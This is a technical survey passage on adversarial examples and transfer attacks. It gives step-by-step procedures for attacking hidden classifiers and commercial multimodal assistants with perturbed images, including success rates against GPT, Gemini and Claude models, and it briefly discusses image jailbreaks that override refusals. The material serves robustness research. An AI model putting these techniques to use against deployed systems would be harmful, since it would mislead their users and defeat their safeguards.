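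Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight and divides the weight between the strong feature and the memorisation feature in the ratio m : n. Lee and colleagues proved that as n grows, clean accuracy on new hard examples rises but robust accuracy on them falls, and both fall on normal examples. For example, suppose the strong feature has a mean of 2 and the weak ones 0.5, the attacker can shift each by 1, and the classifier has a bias of 0.5. With very few hard examples in training, clean and robust accuracy on new hard examples are both about 50%. With as many hard examples as normal ones, clean accuracy on new hard examples is 65% and robust accuracy is 35%, while robust accuracy on normal examples has fallen from 81% to 79%.

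The theorem is fragile. Its proof needs a non-zero bias that stays fixed during training, although the symmetry between the two classes makes a bias unnecessary. With a bias of zero, none of these accuracies would depend on the number of hard examples, as long as there were some of each kind. The derivation also requires inputs of length at most 1, but features with Gaussian noise of variance 1 do not meet this condition. The memorisation feature fails on new data by definition, so the model assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that hard and normal images may not form separate groups in real datasets. A blurred or partly hidden animal can be hard for a network to classify and still have features that a person would recognise after the image is attacked.

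Their experiments are better evidence. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often networks had misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% and lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. An ordinary network trained only on the 10,000 hardest images reached 77.60% clean accuracy, but an adversarially trained one reached 19.92% clean accuracy and 8.68% robust accuracy, the latter below the 10% expected from guessing. Removing more than about a fifth of the images made robustness decline again, and removing hard images helped less when the perturbation budget was smaller.

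## Transfer attacks: using other models to attack a hidden one

The attacks behind RobustBench's figures use the gradients of the model under attack, but companies that run commercial models do not let users compute these. A transfer attack instead uses the gradients of other models, called surrogates. It relies on the early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that an image altered to fool one network often fools others too. Success rates range from nearly zero to nearly 100%, depending on the surrogate, how much the attacker may change the image, and the attacker's goal.

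### The procedure

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, define transfer attacks strictly. The attacker has full access to a surrogate model, but cannot see the victim's parameters or gradients or send it trial images.

1. Download one or more pretrained classifiers to serve as surrogates.
2. Choose an untargeted or a targeted goal and a budget, most often 16/255 in ℓ∞.
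3. Run a gradient attack such as PGD on the surrogates for a fixed number of steps.
4. Save the result as an ordinary image file.
5. Give this file to the victim unchanged and record its answer.

In step 3 the attacker can check whether the image fools the surrogates, but not whether it fools the victim. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, compare this to ordinary machine learning, with the surrogates as the training data and the victim as the test data. The image can therefore overfit, fooling the surrogates but not the victim.

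### Overfitting the surrogate

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255 and, in most tests, a ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. They counted an untargeted attack as successful whenever the victim model misclassified the attacked image.

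FGSM's single step fooled the ResNet-50 itself on 49.2% of the images and VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps (PGD without the random start) raised success on the ResNet-50 to 99.6% but lowered it on VGG-16 to 36.5%. The extra steps evidently exploited details of the ResNet-50's loss that VGG-16 does not share.

Momentum is the most widely used remedy. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and follows its sign:

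gᵏ⁺¹ = μ · gᵏ + ∇ₓL(xᵏ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xᵏ, y)‖₁,

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(gᵏ⁺¹) ).

The ℓ1 norm in the first line scales each new gradient to the same total size, and μ, often set to 1, controls how much older gradients count. Suppose the scaled gradient for one colour value is 3, then −1, then 2, in some small unit. Plain iteration moves the value up, down and up again. With μ = 1, the running total is 3, 2 and 4, so all three steps go up despite the brief reversal at one point. Momentum raised the success rate on VGG-16 from 36.5% to 57.9%.

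Another remedy is to alter the image at random before each gradient computation. The attack then follows the average gradient over K altered copies,

(1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(f(Tₖ(x)), y),

where f is the surrogate and each Tₖ is a random transformation. The first such method, DIM, resizes the image and pads it back to full size. Later ones shift, mask, warp or shuffle parts of it. A perturbation that still works after these changes cannot depend on how the surrogate treats one exact arrangement of pixels. A related method, MEF, looks for perturbations whose neighbours within a small distance also have a high loss, on the reasoning that such a flat region is more likely to extend to other models.

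Feature-level losses are designed to disrupt an intermediate layer of the surrogate rather than its final output, because the intermediate layer is more likely to resemble the layers of other networks. FIA, for instance, masks random parts of the image many times and averages the resulting gradients to find which features matter for the object, then suppresses those features. BFA also tries to separate features that only the surrogate uses from those that other models are likely to share.

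The table gives untargeted success rates from Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests. DIM, FIA and BFA already include momentum. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, and the other networks are convolutional.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
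| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| DIM (resizing and padding) | 98.7% | 71.0% | 57.1% | 27.5% | 45.3% |
| FIA (feature loss) | 98.0% | 71.2% | 40.2% | 12.6% | 33.1% |
| BFA (feature loss) | 98.4% | 94.1% | 84.8% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| MEF (flat regions) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% | 88.3% |
| OPS (many random transformations) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% | 96.3% |

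All of these except FGSM fool the surrogate almost every time, so success on the surrogate hardly predicts success on a victim. The strongest methods also tend to need more computation, because they calculate gradients on many copies of the image at every step.

Other attacks change the surrogate or avoid an optimisation loop. One sends more of the gradient through a ResNet's skip connections, which carry a signal past a block of layers unchanged. It reached 73.2% on VGG-16 and 18.9% on ViT. Another, LTP, trains a separate network to produce perturbations directly. It reached 99.8% on VGG-16 and 53.5% on ViT.

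### Transformers and chosen labels

Perturbations made on a convolutional network transfer less well to transformers than to other convolutional networks. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' tests, attacks using momentum alone had an average success rate of 49.6% on three convolutional networks and 22.8% on four transformers. The difference in design is probably not the whole reason, because an attack that used a ViT as its surrogate worked about equally well on both types, averaging 68.9% on four convolutional networks and 68.5% on three other transformers. Transformers may simply be harder to fool with a perturbation made on another model.

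Forcing a particular wrong label is much harder than causing any error. The next table compares the same attacks with both goals, again using a ResNet-50 as the source model. The targeted versions ran for 300 steps instead of ten, so they did not fail for lack of computation.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T (learned mix of transformations) | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |
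| BSR (shuffled and rotated blocks) | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA (warping) | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| BFA | 94.1% | 4.2% | 52.7% | 1.0% |

An untargeted attack only has to push the image out of the correct class, so it can succeed even if the surrogate and the victim give different wrong answers. A targeted attack works only if the victim assigns the image to the same class as the surrogate, out of a thousand. OPS is the best untargeted attack in this table on both victims, but L2T easily beats it on targeted attacks.

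### How test conditions inflate success

Many papers have compared their attacks with weak ones. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that several later gradient methods did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older attack that smooths the gradient over nearby points. VMI-FGSM had an average success rate of 52.7% across the thirteen models tested, while two of the later methods, AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, reached 36.3% and 39.9%. Some papers on input transformations had compared their methods mainly with gradient methods, which are generally weaker.

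Technical choices also affect the results. Some studies test images with fractional pixel values, which ordinary files can't store, although a real attacker would have to upload a file. Others attack old versions of standard networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend the current ResNet weights in the Torchvision library because they were trained with stronger data augmentation and are more robust than the earlier ones.

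Errors that the victim would have made anyway can also count as successes. The benchmark's adversarially trained victim misclassified 39.7% of the images under plain ten-step iteration and 40.6% with momentum, and many other attacks gave nearly the same figure. But all but one of the targeted attacks succeeded against it at most 0.3% of the time, so the network probably misclassifies most of that 40% without any attack. The exception, OPS, had a targeted success rate of 45.2%, which is odd because its rate on the undefended VGG-16 was only 19.7%.

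Wang, Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by using 500 images that every model in the comparison had classified correctly. They also tested smaller budgets because they suspected that a perturbation of 16/255 can cause errors by spoiling the picture rather than by exploiting a weakness the models share. The table shows the attacks' average success rate on ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

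| Attack | Untargeted, 16/255 | Untargeted, 4/255 | Targeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MEF | 49.4% | 8.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| OPS | 71.9% | 14.3% | 11.7% | 0.3% |

At 4/255 the untargeted version of OPS still fooled its surrogate on 96.4% of the images, so the optimisation had not failed. The high success rates at 16/255 must depend on what the perturbation contains as well as its size, since PGD reached only 6.2% with the same limit. When Wang, Zheng and colleagues ran plain PGD on an adversarially trained Swin-B instead of the ResNet-50, it fooled four undefended networks 78.5% of the time on average, more than the most elaborate attack had achieved from the ResNet-50. OPS from a ConvNeXt-B reached 95.5%. Two papers that use different surrogates can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack.

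OPS fooled a Swin transformer 96.3% of the time in one benchmark and 67.2% in the other, although both used the same attack code, surrogate design and nominal budget. Excluding images that the victim already got wrong can explain only part of this gap, because under plain iteration the Swin transformer misclassified just 15.7% of images in the first benchmark, including any it would have got wrong without an attack. Different versions of the networks may explain much of the rest.

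### More surrogates

An attacker can also make a perturbation less specific to one model by computing it on several at once. For a target label t and T surrogates f₁ to f_T, the ensemble objective is

minimise (1/T) Σᵢ L(fᵢ(x + δ), t), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

An untargeted attack maximises the same average loss, computed with the correct label y. Some attacks average the models' logits or probabilities instead. In Wang, Ge and colleagues' benchmark, using four convolutional surrogates instead of one raised the momentum attack's success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on Swin.

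Most earlier work used fewer than five surrogates. Liu and colleagues used up to 64 ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet to vision transformers. They attacked seven other models, including Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt networks. They took 100 photographs and tried to make the victims label them "cat", "car", "ship", "deer" or "bird", with a budget of 8/255 and 40 steps. For each ensemble size, they chose the surrogates at random. The attack success rate (ASR) followed

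ASR ≈ α · log T + C.

The slope α depended on the target label and the victim's architecture, while C also varied with the attack's settings. With only a few surrogates, the results depended heavily on which ones were drawn.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the success rate is 5% with one surrogate and 65% with 64. That is a gain of 60 percentage points over six doublings, or ten per doubling, so α is 10 / ln 2 ≈ 14.4 points if the logarithm is natural. Going from one model to two adds as much as going from 32 to 64. Reaching 75% would take 128 models, and the line would pass 100% at about 720, so the law has to break down before then.

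The law is fitted to measurements rather than derived from theory. Liu and colleagues proved that if the surrogates were independent random draws from all possible models, the computed image would approach the ideal one at a rate of 1/√T and its excess loss would shrink as 1/T. But they acknowledge that networks trained on ImageNet are not independent draws. The fit has a mean squared error of 0.0023 to 0.0040 depending on the target label, so it typically misses by five or six percentage points.

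They also found the same pattern for untargeted attacks on three victims, but had to reduce the budget to 2/255 to see it, because success otherwise quickly reached 100%. This qualifies the low untargeted rates at 4/255 above, which all came from a single surrogate.

Large ensembles have a problem that Liu and colleagues call gradient conflict. They suggest that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks point in nearly random directions. If so, the gradients cancel when an attack averages them. The average of 64 gradients of equal length at right angles to each other, for example, would be an eighth as long as each one. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the averaged gradient of the usual momentum attack shrank towards zero as T grew, and the optimisation stalled.

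Their main attack, SSA-CWA, avoids this by visiting the surrogates one after another. At each step it does the following.

1. Make several copies of the current image with random changes to its frequency components, and average the first surrogate's gradient over them.
2. Move the image slightly along this gradient, combined with momentum from earlier moves.
3. Repeat from the new position with each of the other surrogates.
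4. Treat the total displacement as a gradient, and use it for one ordinary momentum step from the position reached after the last surrogate.

This favours directions that help against all the surrogates. The logarithmic law appeared only with methods that handle gradient conflict. The plain momentum attack also improved with more surrogates, but it performed worse and did not follow that law.

Gradient conflict seems to matter less for untargeted attacks at moderate ensemble sizes. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) averaged the surrogates' logits in a momentum attack with a budget of 16/255. Average success on eight victim models rose from 72.6% with four surrogates to 93.2% with 20, about nine points per doubling. Gains slowed beyond about 20 surrogates, perhaps because there was little room left to improve. With four surrogates, the CWA method without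 the frequency changes reached 73.2%, hardly better than plain averaging.

Using 20 surrogates takes five times as much time and memory as using four. Yang and colleagues avoided most of this increase by drawing a new random set of four from the 20 at every step, which gave 88.4%. Mixing model families also helped. Four VGG networks reached 65.6% and four DenseNets 76.5%, while one network from each of four families reached 78.5%.

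Liu and colleagues also tested six defended models. Large ensembles of surrogates raised attack success by more than 20% on adversarially trained models, by more than 30% on DiffPure, which cleans images with a diffusion model, and by more than 70% on an earlier denoiser. They conclude that adding surrogates can break state-of-the-art defences, including adversarial training, but their evidence on adversarial training is too weak to support this. One of the two adversarially trained models was trained on FGSM examples, which can leave a network with no robustness to stronger attacks, and the other on examples computed on other models. These methods date from 2016 and 2017, before PGD-based training became the standard.

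### Commercial multimodal models

Models such as GPT-4o answer in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker needs a different objective. Liu and colleagues used the image encoders of 12 open CLIP-style models as surrogates. They altered each photograph so that its representation in every encoder was as close as possible to that of a target picture, such as a photograph of a cat. They asked the commercial model to describe the altered photograph and counted the attack as a success if the description mentioned the target.

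When perturbations were limited to 8/255, GPT-4o mentioned a cat in 58% of cases, and at 16/255 it did so in 99%. For the target "car", the figures were 22% and 52%. The target mattered far more than which model was attacked. At 16/255, success rates across nine commercial and open models ranged from 88% to 99% for "cat" and from 42% to 55% for "car".

This measure is loose, because a description can mention a cat and still identify the original object. A stricter measure also excluded any case in which the victim model's description mentioned noise, poor quality or editing. Success at 8/255 was about 10% lower by the stricter measure, but still above 30% for most targets.

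These models date from 2024, and attackers have since improved their methods as well. M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), succeeded more than 90% of the time on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the reasoning model o1. At every step, it takes a random crop of the attacked photograph and one of the target picture, and changes the photograph to make the surrogates' representations of the two crops more alike. Comparing crops instead of whole pictures puts details of the target into particular regions of the photograph.

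*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) tested these attacks on newer models, using 100 pairs of photographs, eight surrogate encoders and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The victim model described the attacked image and the target image, and the attack counted as a success if the two descriptions scored at least 0.3 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. FOA-Attack, a successor to M-Attack, also matches small patches of the attacked and target images.

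| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-CWA | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 81% | 9% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 84% | 20% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 81% | 64% |

Their own method, VISTA-Proxy, covers parts of the photograph and records which ones most change the answer of an open model, Qwen3-VL. It then concentrates the perturbation on those parts, without querying the victim. With only 100 pairs, the small differences on GPT-5 and Gemini mean little, but the gain on Claude is large. A version that probes the victim itself reached 70% on Claude, but only 19% without its map of sensitive regions.

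The similarity threshold is lenient. The attack usually conveys the general subject of the target picture, but rarely the whole scene. Each target picture had three keywords, and GPT-5's descriptions of the VISTA-Proxy images included or implied at least one in 88% of cases, but all three in only 19%.

SSA-CWA's fall from 99% on GPT-4o to 6% on GPT-5 is weak evidence of progress in robustness. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test, it also scored just 1% on LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023. Imitating a particular photograph is harder than inserting a cat, and the two studies used different surrogates and measures of success. Written reasoning offered little protection against VISTA-Proxy, whose success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 60% with extended thinking and 64% without.

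Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved M-Attack and tested it on still newer models. They noticed that M-Attack's gradients from one step to the next were almost unrelated, even when the crops overlapped heavily. Because a transformer's patches lie on a fixed grid, shifting a crop by a few pixels changes the content of every patch. Their version averages the gradients of several crops at each step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from the mean, the variance of the average over K crops is at most

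σ²/K + ((K − 1)/K) · ρσ².

If K = 10 and the deviations are unrelated, this is a tenth of the original variance. The new version also aims at both the target and a few similar pictures, and uses surrogates with a wider range of patch sizes. It raised the success rate from 40% to 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5.

It is still unclear whether newer models resist transfer attacks better. M-Attack succeeded over 90% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-5 but only 40% on GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that OpenAI's models have become harder to fool. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) found a similar difference between smaller models. An attack that altered both the image and the accompanying text succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but 33% on GPT-5 Nano and 47% on GPT-5 Mini. Claude shows the opposite pattern, as M-Attack succeeded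 9% of the time on Sonnet 4.6 and 85% on Sonnet 5.5. However, these figures come from different research teams, so the jump may reflect their test conditions more than any change in the model.

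## Why adversarial examples transfer, and when they do not

A single perturbation can fool two separately trained networks only if both respond to it similarly, which they can do even with different weights and architectures. Early work looked for the cause of this shared weakness in the networks' gradients and decision boundaries. Later studies compared many pairs of models to find which parts of their design or training produce it.

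### Aligned gradients and nearby boundaries

By the linear approximation behind FGSM, a perturbation δ raises the victim's loss L by about ∇L·δ. With an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation on the surrogate has length ε and points along the surrogate's own gradient. On the victim, it gives

increase in loss ≈ ε · ‖∇L‖₂ · cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would get ε‖∇L‖₂, so cos θ is the share of the effect that survives the transfer. This share can be small and still useful. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.018 with the gradient. A surrogate with a cosine of only 0.1 gives a tenth of the white-box effect, but more than five times the effect of random noise.

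In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) used this approximation to explain results on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware. They found that transfer depends on the size of the victim's gradient as well as the angle, because a victim with small gradients resists both direct and transferred attacks. Attacks also transfer better when the surrogate's loss is stable. A complex model's loss can have peaks that move when someone retrains the model on different data, and an attack that ends at one of these peaks may fail on other models. Simpler models therefore tended to make better surrogates.

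In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted how many orthogonal directions fool two networks at once. Under the linear approximation, if a share α of the largest possible increase in loss is enough for an attack, up to 1/α² orthogonal directions will achieve it. If a fifth is enough, there are up to 25. On two fully connected MNIST networks, with perturbations of ℓ2 length 5, an average of 44 directions fooled the surrogate, and 25 of them also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. Fewer directions transferred between two convolutional networks, where 15 fooled the surrogate and only about two of those also fooled the victim.

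The networks' decision boundaries were also close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far a digit had to move in an adversarial direction to cross them. The surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the boundary of another undefended network was only 0.32 from the surrogate's. A perturbation slightly larger than the surrogate requires will therefore usually cross both. The gap grew to 0.63 when the victim had undergone an early form of adversarial training, which is still far too small to stop a perturbation of length 5.

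The boundaries may be close because the networks learned from the same patterns. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an early version of this idea, in which classifiers that rely on the same weak features are fooled by the same changes to those features. Ilyas and colleagues' account of fragile features is a more developed version. Nakkiran built examples that fooled one network but not others, which shows that a network can also have weaknesses that others do not share.

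Adversarial examples may not transfer between two models even when both are accurate and easy to fool directly. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by building a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

### Attacks on the input and on the representation

Two networks can also compute exactly the same answers in different internal terms. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, used this to separate attacks that transfer from attacks that don't. Suppose that a network turns an image x into H internal values φ(x) and computes its score as

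f(x) = w·φ(x).

A second network uses the same representation after a rotation. Its internal values are Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Q is a rotation matrix, possibly with a reflection. The two rotations cancel when the score is computed, so both networks give the same score to every image, perturbed or not, and any attack on the input transfers perfectly.

Now suppose that the attacker can add a perturbation δ directly to the internal values. On the first network, the best choice of length ε points along w and raises the score by ε‖w‖. On the second, the same δ raises the score by w·(Qδ). The ratio of the two effects is

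R = w·(Qw) / ‖w‖² = cos θ,

where θ is now the angle between w and its rotated copy. In two dimensions, a quarter turn reduces the effect to zero and a half turn reverses it. For a random rotation in H dimensions, R averages zero, is as likely to be negative as positive, and has a typical size of

E|R| ≈ √(2/(πH)).

With H = 512, the width of a ResNet-18's last hidden layer, this is about 0.035, so the effect on the second network is typically 3.5% of the effect on the first, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. The typical size falls only as 1/√H, but the probability of a strong transfer falls exponentially with H. At H = 512, the chance that |R| reaches 0.2 is below one in 10,000.

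Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than random rotations. A rotation would usually change a real network's output, because activation functions act on each value separately. Reordering the neurons of a layer would not change the output, but a perturbation aimed at particular neurons would miss them in the reordered network, so the basic point still holds.

The theorem shows what happens when two networks compute the same function, but not why separately trained networks should come close to doing so. Stevinson and colleagues offer a possible reason in their work on superposition. They proved that two models share the best input attacks if their feature directions have the same lengths and the same angles between them, even if one whole arrangement is rotated relative to the other. In their artificial task, correlations in the data determined how similar these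 arrangements were. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred, and when correlations linked all the classes, 98% did. All these networks had the same design and solved the same task, so these similarities were not enough to make attacks transfer reliably.

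Photographs seem to strongly constrain how the class directions are arranged. Across CIFAR-10 transformers trained from different random starts, the pattern of overlaps between these directions correlated at 0.80 to 0.99.

### The test on ten ResNet-18s

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and computed a single perturbation to make the attacked networks classify all of them as another class. They added it either to the images or to the output of a chosen internal layer. Perturbations of the images worked about as well on new networks as on the attacked ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of the internal layers were just as effective on the attacked networks but rarely worked on new ones. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had diverged least there.

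This supports the distinction, but the perturbations were huge, with ℓ∞ budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, the smallest budget was eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and the largest allowed the attacker to replace the picture entirely. A perturbation of that size could draw the target class over the image, and any good classifier would then classify it as that class. The experiment also provides little evidence about transfer between different architectures.

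Attacks computed on up to seven networks transferred no better than attacks computed on one, whereas Liu and colleagues found a steady gain up to 64 surrogates. For attacks on internal layers, the rotation argument predicts no gain. If the victim's rotation is unrelated to the surrogates', adding surrogates reveals nothing about it. For attacks on the input, several differences between the studies could explain the result:

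- Liu and colleagues' surrogates had many different architectures, while another ResNet-18 adds little variety.
- One ResNet-18 already produced perturbations that transferred almost fully to the others, which left little room for improvement.
- Each perturbation had to work on 20 images at once, and this alone may have prevented it from fitting one network too closely.
- Going from one surrogate to seven is less than three doublings, and Liu and colleagues' results varied widely when they used only a few.

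The single architecture is probably not the whole explanation. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) used one to five surrogates, all ResNet-18s, to guide a query attack on ImageNet. With 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 perturbation needed for a targeted attack fell from 20.46 with one surrogate to 8.39 with five. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also found that targeted attacks succeeded more often with 20 surrogates than with four. Both attacks used the victim model's outputs, so the comparison with Gupta and colleagues is indirect. Repeating the ResNet-18 test at 8/255, with a separate perturbation for each image, would show whether the large perturbation budget hid a gain.

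Gupta and colleagues originally wanted to explain why image jailbreaks, perturbed pictures that make an assistant comply with harmful requests, had failed to transfer between open vision-language models. In these models, a projector trained together with the language model converts the picture into the language model's internal representation. They argue that the picture therefore acts like a perturbation of that representation. Yet perturbed photographs make many commercial models describe the wrong thing. Those attacks change the description of one picture, while the jailbreaks had to override a model's refusals on any request. Gupta and colleagues do not establish which difference matters.

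### Sixty deepfake detectors

To find out which similarities between models matter most for transfer, researchers need many models that differ in a controlled way. For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to tell real faces from manipulated ones. They trained one for each combination of six architectures (three convolutional networks and three transformers), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of these sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

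For each detector, they perturbed 2,000 manipulated images, within a limit of 8/255, to make that detector classify them as authentic. They then tested the perturbed images on the other 59 detectors, which gave 3,540 surrogate–victim pairs. One attack was a version of AutoAttack adapted to two classes. The other, CW-EOT, lowers a Carlini–Wagner loss averaged over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. Both succeeded more than 99% of the time on the detector they attacked directly. On other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%, counting only images that the victim had originally classified as fake.

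The table shows how many percentage points each shared ingredient added to the success rate, comparing pairs that matched in the other properties.

| Shared by surrogate and victim | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Architecture family only (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All these effects were statistically significant, but their order depended on the attack. This may be because CW-EOT's random changes remove details tied to a particular architecture and leave patterns that the detectors learned from common data. That is a guess, since Mamede and colleagues did not measure gradients or representations. The effect of pretraining suggests that a detector keeps some of its starting network's weaknesses after it learns its new task. No group of detectors was reliably better as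 a surrogate. For example, transfer from transformers to convolutional networks was not significantly better than transfer in the other direction.

Each detector is more vulnerable than the low averages suggest. Suppose ten surrogates each produce perturbations that fool the victim on a different tenth of the images. The average success rate is 10%, but for every image, one of the ten perturbations works. Mamede and colleagues therefore also counted an image as broken if a perturbation from any other detector, by either attack, fooled the victim. By this measure, the average success rate was 96.4%, and even the most resistant detector failed on 63.1% of the images.

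A stricter version excluded every surrogate that shared the victim's architecture or had trained on all of the victim's manipulated images. The rate was still 64.5%, mostly because of CW-EOT, which reached 62.6% alone. Surrogates could still share the victim's pretraining, which had the largest effect on CW-EOT. The strict rule also left 60 or 80 candidate perturbations per image, and an attacker would have to query the victim to find out which one worked. Testing the same number of random perturbations would show how many images were simply close to the detector's threshold, which matters because many of the detectors performed poorly on types of manipulation they had not trained on. Each of the 60 configurations was trained only once.

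### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training changes which features a network uses, which affects the perturbations an attacker can compute on it. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a low-compute form of adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 2/255. For the transfer test, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They computed untargeted attacks on 2,000 photographs with each surrogate, using a momentum method and a budget of 16/255. The table gives the victims' average accuracy, so lower figures mean stronger transfer.

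| Images | Ordinary victims | Adversarially trained victims |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.3% | 64.3% |
| Attacked on ordinary surrogates | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Attacked on adversarially trained surrogates | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Adversarial examples transferred better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones, by 35 points against adversarially trained victims but only 6 against ordinary victims. The advantage disappeared for some closely related models. Examples made on an ordinary DenseNet-121 reduced the accuracy of an ordinary DenseNet-201 to 8.5%, while those made on an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 reduced it to 12.0%.

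Awad and colleagues attribute the advantage to what the models respond to. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied mainly on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary one relied mainly on feather texture and background. A perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape is more likely to affect other models too, which fits the fragile-features account.

These results do not show that strong defences fall to transfer attacks, because the budget was eight times the one used in training, and 20 steps of PGD at 5/255 had already reduced all 36 adversarially trained models to below 13% accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues tested more robust classifiers at 4/255. PGD attacks transferred between four adversarially trained networks with different architectures succeeded 5.8% of the time on average, about a fifth of the 30% success rate of PGD used directly on the same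 networks. Between an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, none of seven attacks succeeded more than 6.4% of the time in either direction, so sharing an architecture did little to help transfer when the training differed.

To look for a shared weakness, they marked whether a network responds positively, negatively or hardly at all to each colour value in an image. The resulting maps were consistently similar among robust networks, but there was almost no similarity among ordinary networks or between ordinary and robust ones. This comparison is a coarser measure of the gradient alignment that Demontis and colleagues studied.

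Attacks transferred more readily between robust image encoders. Wang, Zheng and colleagues placed three adversarially trained encoders in the same LLaVA-1.5 assistant. Attacks computed on FARE succeeded against SimCLIP, a similar encoder, 11.6% of the time, almost as often as direct attacks (12.8%). Attacks computed on the original CLIP encoder never succeeded against either. The robust encoders share an architecture and were all trained starting from CLIP, so their common weakness may not come only from adversarial training.

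### Purifiers that fail together

Wang, Zheng and colleagues found the highest transfer rates among purifiers, defences that clean an image before passing it to a classifier. They tested two filters, JPEG compression and five diffusion-based methods, all with the same ordinary ResNet-50 as the classifier. An attack on the classifier alone, at 4/255, succeeded against these eight purifiers 5% to 33% of the time. They then ran PGD through a ninth purifier, a fast diffusion model with three denoising steps, and averaged the gradient over five random runs at each PGD step. The resulting images succeeded against the original eight, which the attack had never used, 58.0% to 96.2% of the time, with an average of 79.5%.

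The attacker had full access to the classifier, so only the purifier was hidden. Wang, Zheng and colleagues point out that access to the classifier is not enough for the attack to work. When they ran the attack through a simple averaging filter instead, it succeeded less than 14% of the time against four of the five diffusion purifiers. Hiding the classifier as well would probably reduce the success rate considerably, since PGD images from one ordinary ResNet-50 rarely fooled other ordinary networks at this budget.

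### Secrecy as a defence

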